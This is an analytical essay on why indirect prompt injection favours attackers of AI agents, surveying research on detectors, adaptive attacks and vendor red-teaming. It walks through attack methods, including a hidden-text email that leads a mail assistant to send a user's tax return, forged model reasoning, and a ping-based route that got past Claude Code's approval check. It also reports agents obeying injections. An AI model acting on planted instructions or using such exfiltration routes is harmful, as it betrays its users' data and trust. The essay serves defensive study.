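# Why prompt injection favours the attacker, and what follows for the defence of AI agents

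## How injected instructions reach an agent, and why one success is enough

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that reads text and predicts what text should come next. An attacker places instructions in material the model will read, and the model acts on them as though they carried authority. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the system. In the indirect form, a third party plants them in an email, a web page or a file, and the model reads them while carrying out an honest user's task. From here on, "injection" means the indirect form.

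Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents. An agent is a language model that can call tools to carry out a user's task, for example by sending mail, running code or opening web pages. A misled agent may therefore send a payment or delete a file, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the attack to phishing, with the AI in place of the person the scammer tries to trick.

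Damianakis and Psounis (2026) report in *SoK* that researchers now broadly treat prompt injection as a problem they can contain but not cure. Researchers disagree about how to contain it. Some hold that a patient attacker will always get past filters, others that the success rate of attacks can be reduced to an acceptable level, and others that an agent's powers must be limited on the assumption that someone will deceive it. All three positions reflect the fact that the defender has to stop every planted text on every channel, because the attacker needs only one to work.

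### One planted email

An attacker could target a mail assistant that reads its user's mail, calendar and shared files, and any web page it needs, and that can send mail and open links. The attacker emails a routine question about an invoice to the user's public address. Below the question, the attacker uses white text on a white background to hide a request to find the user's latest tax return in the shared files and mail it to an outside address.

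The next morning the user asks for a summary of her unread mail. The program around the model uses the mail tool to fetch twelve messages and adds their text to what the model reads, after the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. The model usually receives the characters without their colour, so the white lettering no longer hides anything. The model then predicts what should follow. It should write a summary, but because the text also contains the attacker's clear and specific request, it may call the file-search tool instead. If it does, the program executes the call, because the assistant is permitted to search files, and adds the tax return to the text. The model next calls the mail tool with the document attached, and the attacker obtains the file without a software bug or a stolen password. The model then writes the summary, and nothing on the user's screen shows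 that a file has been sent.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar demonstration against the company's own browser agent. An automated attacker that OpenAI had trained placed an email in a test inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. Outsiders have begun to attempt such attacks too. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security vendor Barracuda has found phishing emails written to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000. Such counts do not measure how often agents obey the injections.

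Injection differs from jailbreaking, in which someone tries to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. The request in a planted email can be one an assistant would normally carry out, such as mailing a tax return, and be wrong only because of who made it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore does little to stop such requests.

### One sequence of tokens

The model has no dependable way to tell who wrote each part of its input. Before the model processes anything, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts them in a single sequence, which might contain the developer's instructions, the user's request and twelve emails. The first layer of the model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "send" gets the same embedding whether the developer or a stranger wrote it, and the later layers process all the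 embeddings together.

Developers use special markers to show where the user's turn or a tool's result begins, and they train the model to give some parts of its input more weight than others. In the vendors' documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, tool outputs, web pages, retrieved documents, uploaded files and automatically stored memories are in the lowest tier and have no authority. But a marker is only one influence on the model's prediction, and it competes with the wording of the text it encloses.

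Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured the competition between a passage's role marker and its style. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in the markers for five roles, including the user, a tool and the model's own reasoning, and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then put a whole short conversation about gardening, including passages of the model's own reasoning, under the user's marker. The classifier gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and a 2% probability of being the user's words, which showed that style had overridden the marker.

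The same confusion correlated with real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Another test by Ye and colleagues gives stronger evidence of a cause. They forged passages of reasoning to justify a forbidden request, then reworded them to remove the target model's characteristic style while keeping the argument. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models in these tests date from 2025, and later ones may well resist this forgery, but the results still show that a model can infer a text's source from its style, which the attacker controls.

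*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes one that rotates the embeddings of data tokens, so that the same word is represented differently as data than as an instruction. Models with this change score better on separation, but the improvement is one of degree, and they can still act on instructions in the rotated text.

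*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, argues that a guarantee is impossible in principle for the usual designs. Suppose an ideal observer sees one internal representation and must say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely. Its lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distributions of trusted and untrusted representations differ. TV ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical and the observer can only guess, to 1, when they do not overlap and it never errs. At a TV of 0.98, it still errs once in a hundred cases on average.

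The raw embeddings of trusted and untrusted texts clearly overlap because the texts share most of their words. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not derive, that the context-dependent representations deeper in the model overlap too, so the harder half of their argument depends on that assumption. The theorem also rules out only a perfect defence. It sets no minimum for the share of attacks that succeed, so a defender who would tolerate one failure in a million can accept the theorem in full. Pant and colleagues exempt designs that enforce separation by construction, such as those in which a program outside the model decides which tool calls go ahead.

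### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack that programmers know how to prevent. Programs use SQL to give commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting whatever a visitor types, such as a surname, into a half-finished line of SQL. If a visitor types a quotation mark and then a command, the quotation mark ends the surname early and the database runs the command. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, would abandon a translation when the passage contained contrary instructions. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out the parallel and proposed the name "prompt injection".

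Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname and sends the surname separately, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command. Willison hoped for a model that would similarly take instructions and data as two separate inputs. One version of GPT-3 already had two such fields, and injections in the data field still worked. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he thought the two-input solution was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

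The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since taken a similar position in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C. He warns that the comparison with SQL injection misleads experienced security staff, who expect the same kind of fix. A database separates instructions from data, but inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", so injection may never be fully mitigated. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

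Commands are harder to distinguish from data in natural language than in SQL. SQL has a formal grammar, so a parser can decide whether any string is a command, but there is no grammar for deciding whether "please send the figures to Anna by Friday" is an order to the mail assistant or a sentence it should summarise.

The other difficulty is that users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds. A user may tell the mail assistant to deal with whatever Anna asked for in her last message. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that people give agents incomplete tasks and expect them to fill in the details from what they discover. A parameterised query works because a surname never needs to act as a command, but an email sometimes does. A separator that stripped every instruction out of incoming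 text would stop the attack, but it would also stop the assistant from doing tasks like this one. The defender therefore needs a rule for which of the instructions an agent finds it may act on in which task.

### Routes, attempts, targets and the last move

In Willison's early cases, the attacker typed to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is outside the conversation, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that invisible text on a web page still affected Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, when it read the page from a browser sidebar. They also listed ways to deliver the text: leaving it where a search will find it, emailing it to the target, hiding it in an image, or persuading the user to copy and paste it. They argued that having a model process text retrieved from outside is analogous to running a stranger's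 program.

A route is any channel through which outside text reaches an agent. Untrusted content is anything the agent reads through a route that neither its user nor its developer wrote or vouched for. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) collects thirty-six incidents and research demonstrations from February 2023 to January 2026, including the cases below.

| Route | Who can write to it | A documented case |
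|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone with the address | Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025 |
| Web page | Anyone who publishes or comments online | Bing Chat, February 2023 |
| Calendar | Anyone who can send an invitation | Google Assistant, August 2025 |
| File | Anyone who can share or supply a document | Notion AI, January 2026 |
| Tool result | Anyone who can file a ticket in a connected system | The coding tool Cursor, August 2025 |
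| Stored memory | Anyone who got in once by another route | ChatGPT, September 2024 |

The mail assistant has the first four from the start, and every new connection adds another. If a defence covers email but not calendar invitations, the attacker can use an invitation.

Being able to repeat an attack is a separate advantage. Sending a second email takes about as little effort as sending the first, and because models choose their output partly at random, the same text can fail once and work later. In two public competitions whose entries Damianakis and Psounis analysed, about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective. That figure pools skilled and unskilled entrants, so it doesn't estimate any one attacker's odds, but it does show that an attacker can succeed even when most of their texts fail. However, David C notes that an attacker will probably have to hone an attack, and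 that failed tool calls in the logs can expose them while they do it.

Brodt and colleagues observe that one poisoned page or document can compromise every user whose application retrieves it, with no further effort from the attacker. An attacker who wants a tax return, but doesn't care whose, can therefore write one injection and wait for an application to retrieve it.

The attacker also moves last, because a company has to release its defence before anyone can attack it, and the attacker picks his method afterwards. Damianakis and Psounis put the number of possible fifty-token texts at about 10^250, for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Most of these are gibberish, and they sort the workable attacks into only six basic mechanisms, so the real choice is far narrower. But within each mechanism the attacker can reword an attack as often as he likes, which is why David C is wary of any filter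 that blocks known bad phrases. OpenAI built its automated attacker around this advantage. It tries a draft on a simulated copy of the agent and uses the results to revise it several times before committing to a final version.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Let p be the chance that a single try succeeds. The try fails with chance 1 − p. If the tries are independent, k of them all fail with chance (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

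1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose that an attacker can reach an agent by 20 routes and that the defence blocks 99% of attempts on each. The chance p that a single attempt succeeds is then 0.01. If the attacker tries each route once, the chance that all 20 attempts fail is 0.99^20, or about 0.82, so at least one gets through about 18% of the time. To reduce that to 1%, the defender would have to block 99.95% of attempts on every route.

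| Tries | 99% blocked | 99.9% blocked | 99.99% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |

Each additional nine in the blocking rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, means an attacker needs roughly ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. How much this helps the defender depends on how much effort each attempt takes, and sending an email takes very little.

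The 18% in the example assumes that the tries are independent, which is a strong assumption. With p fixed at 1% for every try, the total chance can be anywhere from 1% to 20%. It stays near 1% if the tries succeed or fail together, as they may when the attacker sends the same text down all 20 routes to the same model. It reaches 20%, slightly above the example's 18%, if no two tries ever succeed together. These limits don't apply to an attacker who learns from failure, because p then rises from one try to the next. Only measurement can show how real success rates grow with the number of attempts.

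If 10,000 people use the mail assistant and a planted email has a 0.1% chance of working on each, the attacker can expect ten successes on average, whether or not the cases are independent. If they are independent, each campaign compromises roughly ten accounts. If the assistants share a weakness and all fail together, most campaigns compromise no accounts and about one in a thousand compromises all 10,000. Each user's risk is 0.1% either way, but the company that runs the assistant should take the difference into account.

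### The stages of a single attack

Within a single attack, the odds favour the defender. The attacker needs only one route to work, but every stage on that route must succeed: the text has to arrive, the model has to obey it, the obedience has to lead to an action, and the action has to deliver something to the attacker. The p in the formula is therefore the product of the probabilities of these stages, and reducing any one of them to zero makes p zero. If a planted email has a 90% chance of arriving, the model then obeys in 20% of cases, half of those lead to a completed tool call, and 90% of the calls get the document out, the whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time.

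Brodt and colleagues divide attacks more finely, into seven stages that include lasting storage in the agent's memory and spread to other users. The 2023 attacks in their collection used two or three stages, and some later ones used five. A longer chain gives the defender more stages to block, but attackers can skip stages, so blocking one helps only if the attack needs it. Clearing an agent's memory, for example, does nothing against an email that does its damage within a minute. Some attacks don't even need to deliver anything to the attacker. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) lists a malware sample that contains text meant to make an AI analyst mark it as harmless. The forged resignation also did its harm once the letter was sent. Blocking every path by which data can leave would stop the theft of the tax return, but not these attacks.

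A stage can also contain alternatives of its own, and it is broken only when all of them are blocked. The mail assistant can pass a document out by mail, or by opening a link whose address contains the text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an alternative of this kind defeated a safeguard in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown places, but it let through "ping", a command that checks whether another computer responds. Ping first looks up that computer's name, and an injected instruction could put stolen keys in the name.

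It therefore matters where in the chain a control sits. To stop injected instructions as they arrive, the defender has to cover every route. A rule that limits the agent's actions covers all the routes at once. For example, if the mail assistant may write only to people in the user's address book, that limit applies whether the order came from an email, a calendar invitation or a web page.

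## The view that filters cannot stop an attacker who adapts

Developers often try to stop injections with a detector, a separate model or rule that classifies each incoming item as an injection or as harmless and blocks what it flags. Detectors are easy to add because the agent itself stays the same. Several prominent researchers argue that detectors give no security guarantee, and that neither do other defences that rely on a model's judgement, such as extra instructions in the prompt or special training. They expect an attacker who can rewrite a text after each failed attempt to eventually find one that works. These researchers include Willison, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich. Carlini and Tramèr both broke published defences of image classifiers before turning to language models.

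Vendors commonly claim that their detectors catch 95% of attacks, which Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls a failing grade in web security. In *How to stop AI’s “lethal trifecta”*, Willison (2025) goes further and writes that in application security "99% is a failing grade". He argues that if 1% of attacks get through, an attacker will find one of them. He was responding to an article in *The Economist* that urged AI engineers to work like Victorian bridge-builders, who used more iron than they needed because they could not trust it. Extra iron protects against chance faults, but an attacker deliberately looks for the weak point.

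Willison (2025) answers the common objection that no security measure works every time by pointing to parameterised queries, which do if programmers apply them correctly. A programmer who learns of a mistake can correct it and restore complete protection. When a detector misses 1% of attacks, there is no comparable mistake to correct. It is reasonable to want a complete fix, but a partial one can still be useful, depending on how well it works against people who are trying to defeat it.

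### How a detector decides

Meta's Prompt Guard is a typical detector. Microsoft Azure's catalogue page for the first version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, describes a classifier small enough to run before every call to the main model without specialised hardware. Meta trained it on harmless web text, ordinary prompts and instructions, known injections and jailbreaks, and its own synthetic injections. From labelled examples like these, a classifier learns to score text between 0 and 1, with attacks scoring high and harmless text low. When an email arrives, the classifier scores it, and the surrounding software blocks it if the score is above a threshold, often 0.5.

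Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless items. If some harmless items score higher than some attacks, no threshold separates the two groups. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) gives an example from a banking task in AgentDojo, a widely used test environment in which agents do office-style work while the tester plants injections in their tool results. The user asked the agent to change a password, and the tool returned a one-line message confirming the change. PIGuard, a detector released in 2025, gave that message a score of 1.00. Software that dropped flagged items would have ruined the task even though there was no attack.

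False alarms matter so much because attacks are rare. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a detector screens a million items and that ten of them contain injections, which is close to the rate in the web scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite. The detector catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. On average it then produces

- 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 correct catches, or about 10, and
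- 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 false alarms.

Only about one flagged item in a thousand is an attack, so a person who reviews the flagged items may well stop reading them closely. If the software deletes the flagged items instead, it also deletes 10,000 honest ones. The mail assistant that reads twelve messages each morning would lose at least one honest message on about 11% of mornings, assuming that the errors are independent. The detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for its false alarms not to outnumber the attacks it catches.

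### What detectors catch when false alarms are rare

For this reason, researchers often compare detectors at the threshold where each wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. Many perform poorly at that threshold. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that even at its default threshold, the first Prompt Guard caught only 22.8% of attacks while blocking about 3% of harmless use, a false-alarm rate the paper considers too high for practical deployment. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) pooled several test collections and found that its detectors caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks at 1% false alarms. Attacks made up 88% of this artificial mixture, so the figures are a weaker guide to performance on a real inbox.

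Liu's results vary more, and some are much better. He ran fifteen detectors on harmless tool results from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a simulation of customer-service work, with and without injections added. At the default thresholds, the share of harmless results that a detector flagged ranged from none to over 90%. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of the harmless AgentDojo results. Since a single flagged result can stop a task, it would have blocked 69% of tasks.

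| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (2025) | 2% | 53% | 95% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M (2025) | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 82% | 100% | 38% |

The table gives the share of injections that three of the detectors caught at 1% false alarms. BIPIA is an older test collection of emails, tables and code. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which explains its 95% there. Horizon-Labs' developers used nothing from the three collections but trained it on the kind of text that agents read, and it did best on both agent tests with almost no false alarms. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training data. Advertised figures are therefore a poor guide to performance elsewhere. On its page *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Groq, which hosts the model, claims 97.5% detection at 1% false alarms, well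 above all three of Liu's measurements.

Changing a detector's threshold does not always help. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained detectors that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Such a detector still raised false alarms on about a third of harmless prompts about security taken from public sources. Shire and Kim then tried the whole range of thresholds on three designs and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher and false alarms on these prompts at 10% or lower. They chose the prompts to be difficult, so ordinary mail would probably cause fewer false alarms.

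Horizon-Labs shows that a detector can have a high catch rate and few false alarms, at least on familiar kinds of text. But Liu, Shire and Kim used static tests, which run a fixed list of attacks. Liu describes his detection rates as upper bounds because an attacker who targeted a particular detector would lower them.

### Static tests and adaptive attacks

Static tests usually reuse texts from earlier research, written to fool some other system. Schulhoff, who runs the HackAPrompt series of prompt-injection competitions, argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that this makes a detector look better than it is. In an adaptive attack, the attacker instead targets the particular defence in place and revises the attack using feedback from failed attempts.

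A detector that blocks 99% of a fixed list of texts may let the remaining 1% through every time. An attacker who finds one of those texts can send it repeatedly. The 99% is an average over texts that the tester chose, whereas the attacker sends only texts that have already worked. It therefore can't be used in the formula for repeated tries, which assumes that each new email has an independent chance of getting through.

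In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the difference. Their team of fourteen included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the models that such defences protect. Following a cryptographic convention from 1883, they assumed that the attacker knows how the defence works. They also gave the attacker ample computing power, to find out whether a defence could be broken at all rather than how much effort it would take.

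### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues chose twelve defences in four families. Two of the twelve mainly address jailbreaks and the other ten address injection.

- Prompting defences change the text around the outside content. Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart from the rest, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content, and RPO adds a computer-optimised passage meant to prevent jailbreaks.
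- Training defences expose the model to attacks in advance. They are Circuit Breakers, which is aimed at jailbreaks, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Filtering defences are detectors: Protect AI, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate. They are Data Sentinel and MELON.

The automated attacks all repeat the same loop. A program proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to the attacker's goal, and uses the best to improve the next batch. The three kinds of attack differ mainly in how they produce new candidates.

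A gradient attack uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which replacement tokens would make the attacker's desired output more likely. It requires access to those calculations, and Nasr and colleagues found it unreliable. They used it only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time.

In a reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model writes the attack texts, and training rewards it for those that score well. The model ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each target, and training adjusted its weights between sessions. It broke RPO in 98% of cases, Circuit Breakers in 100%, and StruQ in every case tried.

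The search attack is modelled on evolution. A language model writes eight variations on earlier attempts, a program runs them against the defended agent, and another model rates each result from 1 to 10. The program keeps a varied pool of the best texts to draw on in the next round, and it can query the agent at most 800 times. Nasr and colleagues ran this attack on the eight defences they tested in AgentDojo, using a subset of 80 scenarios.

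| Defence | Static attacks | Search attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | 23% | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

The search column gives the share of scenarios in which the attack found at least one working text within its 800 queries, not the chance that a single email works. The four detectors protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, and the MELON figures are for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The starting rates also depend on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting let the static attacks through in 28% of scenarios, hardly better than the 30% without a defence.

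GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, is the clearest example of how a static test can mislead. Without any added defence, it resisted the static attack in every scenario, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of them.

The secret checks also failed. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text, and treats failure to repeat the word as a sign that the model obeyed the text. The reinforcement-learning attack found texts that passed this check and still diverted the main model to the attacker's task, which the model performed with over 80% accuracy. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, MELON attributes them to something in the tool results. Given a description of MELON, the search program soon produced texts that took effect only in the run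 with the user's request.

Nasr and colleagues say the detectors failed because many successful attack texts neither looked harmful nor told the agent to disregard its user. These texts presented the attacker's goal as a routine step that the user's task required. A detector could flag them only by also flagging a great deal of ordinary office correspondence. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four detectors, interfered with legitimate work, reducing the share of users' tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Prompt Guard left that figure almost unchanged at 72% but stopped very few attacks.

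### The contest with human attackers

The fourth kind of attack came from an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote a text, submitted it and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran. They did not know which defence, if any, was in place. Shorter successful texts earned more points, so people kept refining texts that already worked. They defeated every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

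Most submissions failed, however. In one challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, and 0.4% succeeded when MELON protected it. A defence can therefore make each attempt much less likely to succeed and still be broken when many people keep trying.

Nasr and colleagues compared human contestants with an automated search attack on the 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the contestants, counted as one group, succeeded in all. The comparison favours the group, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario while the search ran once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The contest is therefore better evidence of what a large crowd can do than of how any one skilled attacker compares with an automated search.

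In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) concluded that fixed example attacks are almost useless for evaluating defences. Nasr and colleagues hope that harder tests will lead to reliable defences, but Willison does not expect any soon.

### Detecting an injection as detecting a lie

OpenAI, which sells agents and trains them to resist injection, reached a similar conclusion about filters by a different argument. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) says that early injections were blunt commands, such as an instruction to AI agents added to a Wikipedia article. As models learned to ignore these, attackers turned to social engineering, the methods that con artists use on people. A filter then has to decide whether a plausible message is honest, which OpenAI compares to detecting a lie or misinformation, often without the necessary context.

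Its example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up about a company restructuring, with a short to-do list. Further down, it says the reader's AI assistant has permission to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a compliance system, which is actually the attacker's. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new-employee process. That rate comes from one email and one request that suited it, so it can't be used to estimate how often injections succeed on average.

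Nothing in the wording of such an email shows that it is false. A human assistant might recall that no restructuring meeting took place, or know that the company has no such compliance system. A classifier that sees only the email lacks this information. More training examples may therefore not be enough, because an honest and a dishonest message can contain the same words.

Liu tested a simple way to give detectors more context. He gave two general-purpose language models the user's request along with each tool result and asked whether the result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. At 1% false alarms, the models caught between 54% and 78% of injections in the two agent tests, less than the best dedicated detectors. Both models were small, with seven and eight billion parameters, so a larger one might do better. But the user's request alone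 does not show whether the sender is telling the truth.

OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model's safety training leads it to refuse. It concludes that developers should supplement such model-based defences by limiting the harm a deceived agent can do, much as a company caps the refunds a customer-service worker may give.

### Budgets, feedback and ordinary attackers

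The most obvious objection to *The Attacker Moves Second* is that real attackers rarely have such good conditions. The search attack received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, and the contestants could read the agent's reasoning. A stranger who emails someone's private assistant usually gets no feedback, and hundreds of failed attempts might alert the owner.

This reply has some merit, but the attacks needed less effort than "large budget" suggests. In the scenarios where the search succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries to find the first working text, depending on the defence and the model. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, used ordinary AI coding assistants to read the code of three defences and write attacks against them, and raised success rates by up to 50–60%. An attacker can also practise out of the victim's sight, because many detectors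 are free to download and anyone can open an account with a commercial assistant. But the victim's assistant will have different instructions and different mail, so a text that works on the practice copy may fail against the victim.

The results also can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues tested each one roughly as its inventors had, on different benchmarks and with different attacks, and they warn that the numbers are not necessarily comparable. They left out designs that fix the agent's sequence of tool calls before it reads any outside text, because their attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Their findings therefore count against defences that depend on a model recognising or resisting an attack, but don't show how well limits enforced by ordinary software would hold. Because of the same weakness, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* restricts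 what an agent may do until someone can reliably detect injections.

Nasr and colleagues call detectors a useful but limited part of a wider defence, and do not advise developers to remove them. They grant that detectors are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Schulhoff, who co-wrote the paper, goes further in his own essay, arguing that detectors make their owners overconfident and did not discourage contestants, who simply took somewhat longer. But contestants want prizes and have chosen to spend time on the problem, whereas a criminal who sends one text to a million addresses may not bother to refine it. Schulhoff also sells courses and attack-testing services, which compete with detectors for the same security budgets.

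Stronger models may also weaken the case. GPT-5 Mini resisted attacks better than the other models in most of the tests, and the search attack's success rate against it fell to 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search budget would raise these rates, but they did not test one.

A later public challenge gave attackers many more attempts and ended differently. Willison, in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports that Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and try to make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. Real attempts vary in skill, so the best attacker's chance could be higher. Irarrázaval had also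 instructed the assistant never to reveal credentials, run commands or alter its own files because of an email. Such blanket rules are easier to follow than a request to act on some emails and not others, which requires judgement.

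## The view that the success rate can be made low enough to accept

Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell agents that read untrusted content, argue that they can make successful attacks rare by training their models to resist injections, watching for attacks and fixing weaknesses quickly. Neither company promises to stop every injection. In December 2025, OpenAI compared injection to scams and social engineering and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic wrote in late 2025 that no browser agent is immune and that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

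Banks treat card fraud in much this way. They block suspicious payments, cancel stolen cards and absorb the remaining losses, because the cards earn far more than the thieves take. By this standard, a defence is worth having if it halves the number of successful attacks or doubles the work each one takes, even though a persistent attacker sometimes gets through. Willison's comparison with parameterised queries, which stop SQL injection completely, would then set too high a standard. The argument depends on how low the success rate is, how reliably anyone has measured it, and how much harm each success does.

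### How OpenAI searches for attacks and repairs weaknesses

OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Fortune (2025) soon reported that several users had shared injections that worked against it. In December, OpenAI described the cycle it uses to find and repair such weaknesses:

1. The automated attacker, a language model, writes an injection with a harmful goal, such as making the agent send a bank payment. It revises the text against the simulated agent, whose full reasoning and actions it can read.
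2. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led the attacker to succeed.
3. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to ignore the injections and keep to the user's task. It gives priority to attacks that the current version fails to resist.
4. Engineers study the successful attacks and improve the safeguards around the model, such as its monitoring and the safety instructions in its prompt. The attacker then starts on the improved agent.

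OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because an attack on an agent can take many steps, and often only the last one shows whether it has worked. An earlier paper, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), proposed generating the rewards for this kind of training automatically, because injections can have so many different goals that no single automatic grader can judge them all. The Atlas attacker learned to lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

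The loop is meant to counter the attacker's advantage of moving last. OpenAI attacks its own agent before outsiders can, and unlike them it can read the agent's private reasoning, knows how the defences work and has a great deal of computing power. Outsiders can still attack after each release, but OpenAI hopes to have already found and fixed the weaknesses they would try to exploit.

OpenAI can also copy techniques from the real attacks it notices and feed them into the loop. It says its automated monitors scan for injections continuously. But OpenAI is less likely to hear about an injection that gets past the monitors, especially if, like the theft of the tax return, it leaves nothing on the user's screen.

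OpenAI described how the loop works but published no success rates or repair times with the December update, so its account doesn't show how much the loop helps. Six months later, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company LayerX had got several AI browsers, including Atlas, to bypass their guardrails. This single demonstration shows that the loop had not found every attack, though the success rate could still be low.

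### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

A developer could instead train a model on a fixed list of known injections. The model learns to resist those texts and others like them, but once every attack on the list fails, further training on it teaches the model little. An attacker can then search for a kind of text that isn't on the list. MetaSecAlign, a model trained on attacks prepared in advance, resisted almost all the static attacks that Nasr and colleagues tried, but not their search attack.

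OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker of the same name that OpenAI trained at the same time as a varied group of defending models. Each practice scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, for example the body of an email, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool. GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes a defender fail. A defender earns one when it resists the attack and completes its original task, since it could otherwise earn rewards by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

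By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model that OpenAI set it against, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had found an attack that forges the model's own reasoning, much like the attack by Ye and colleagues. This attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce the model's general capabilities.

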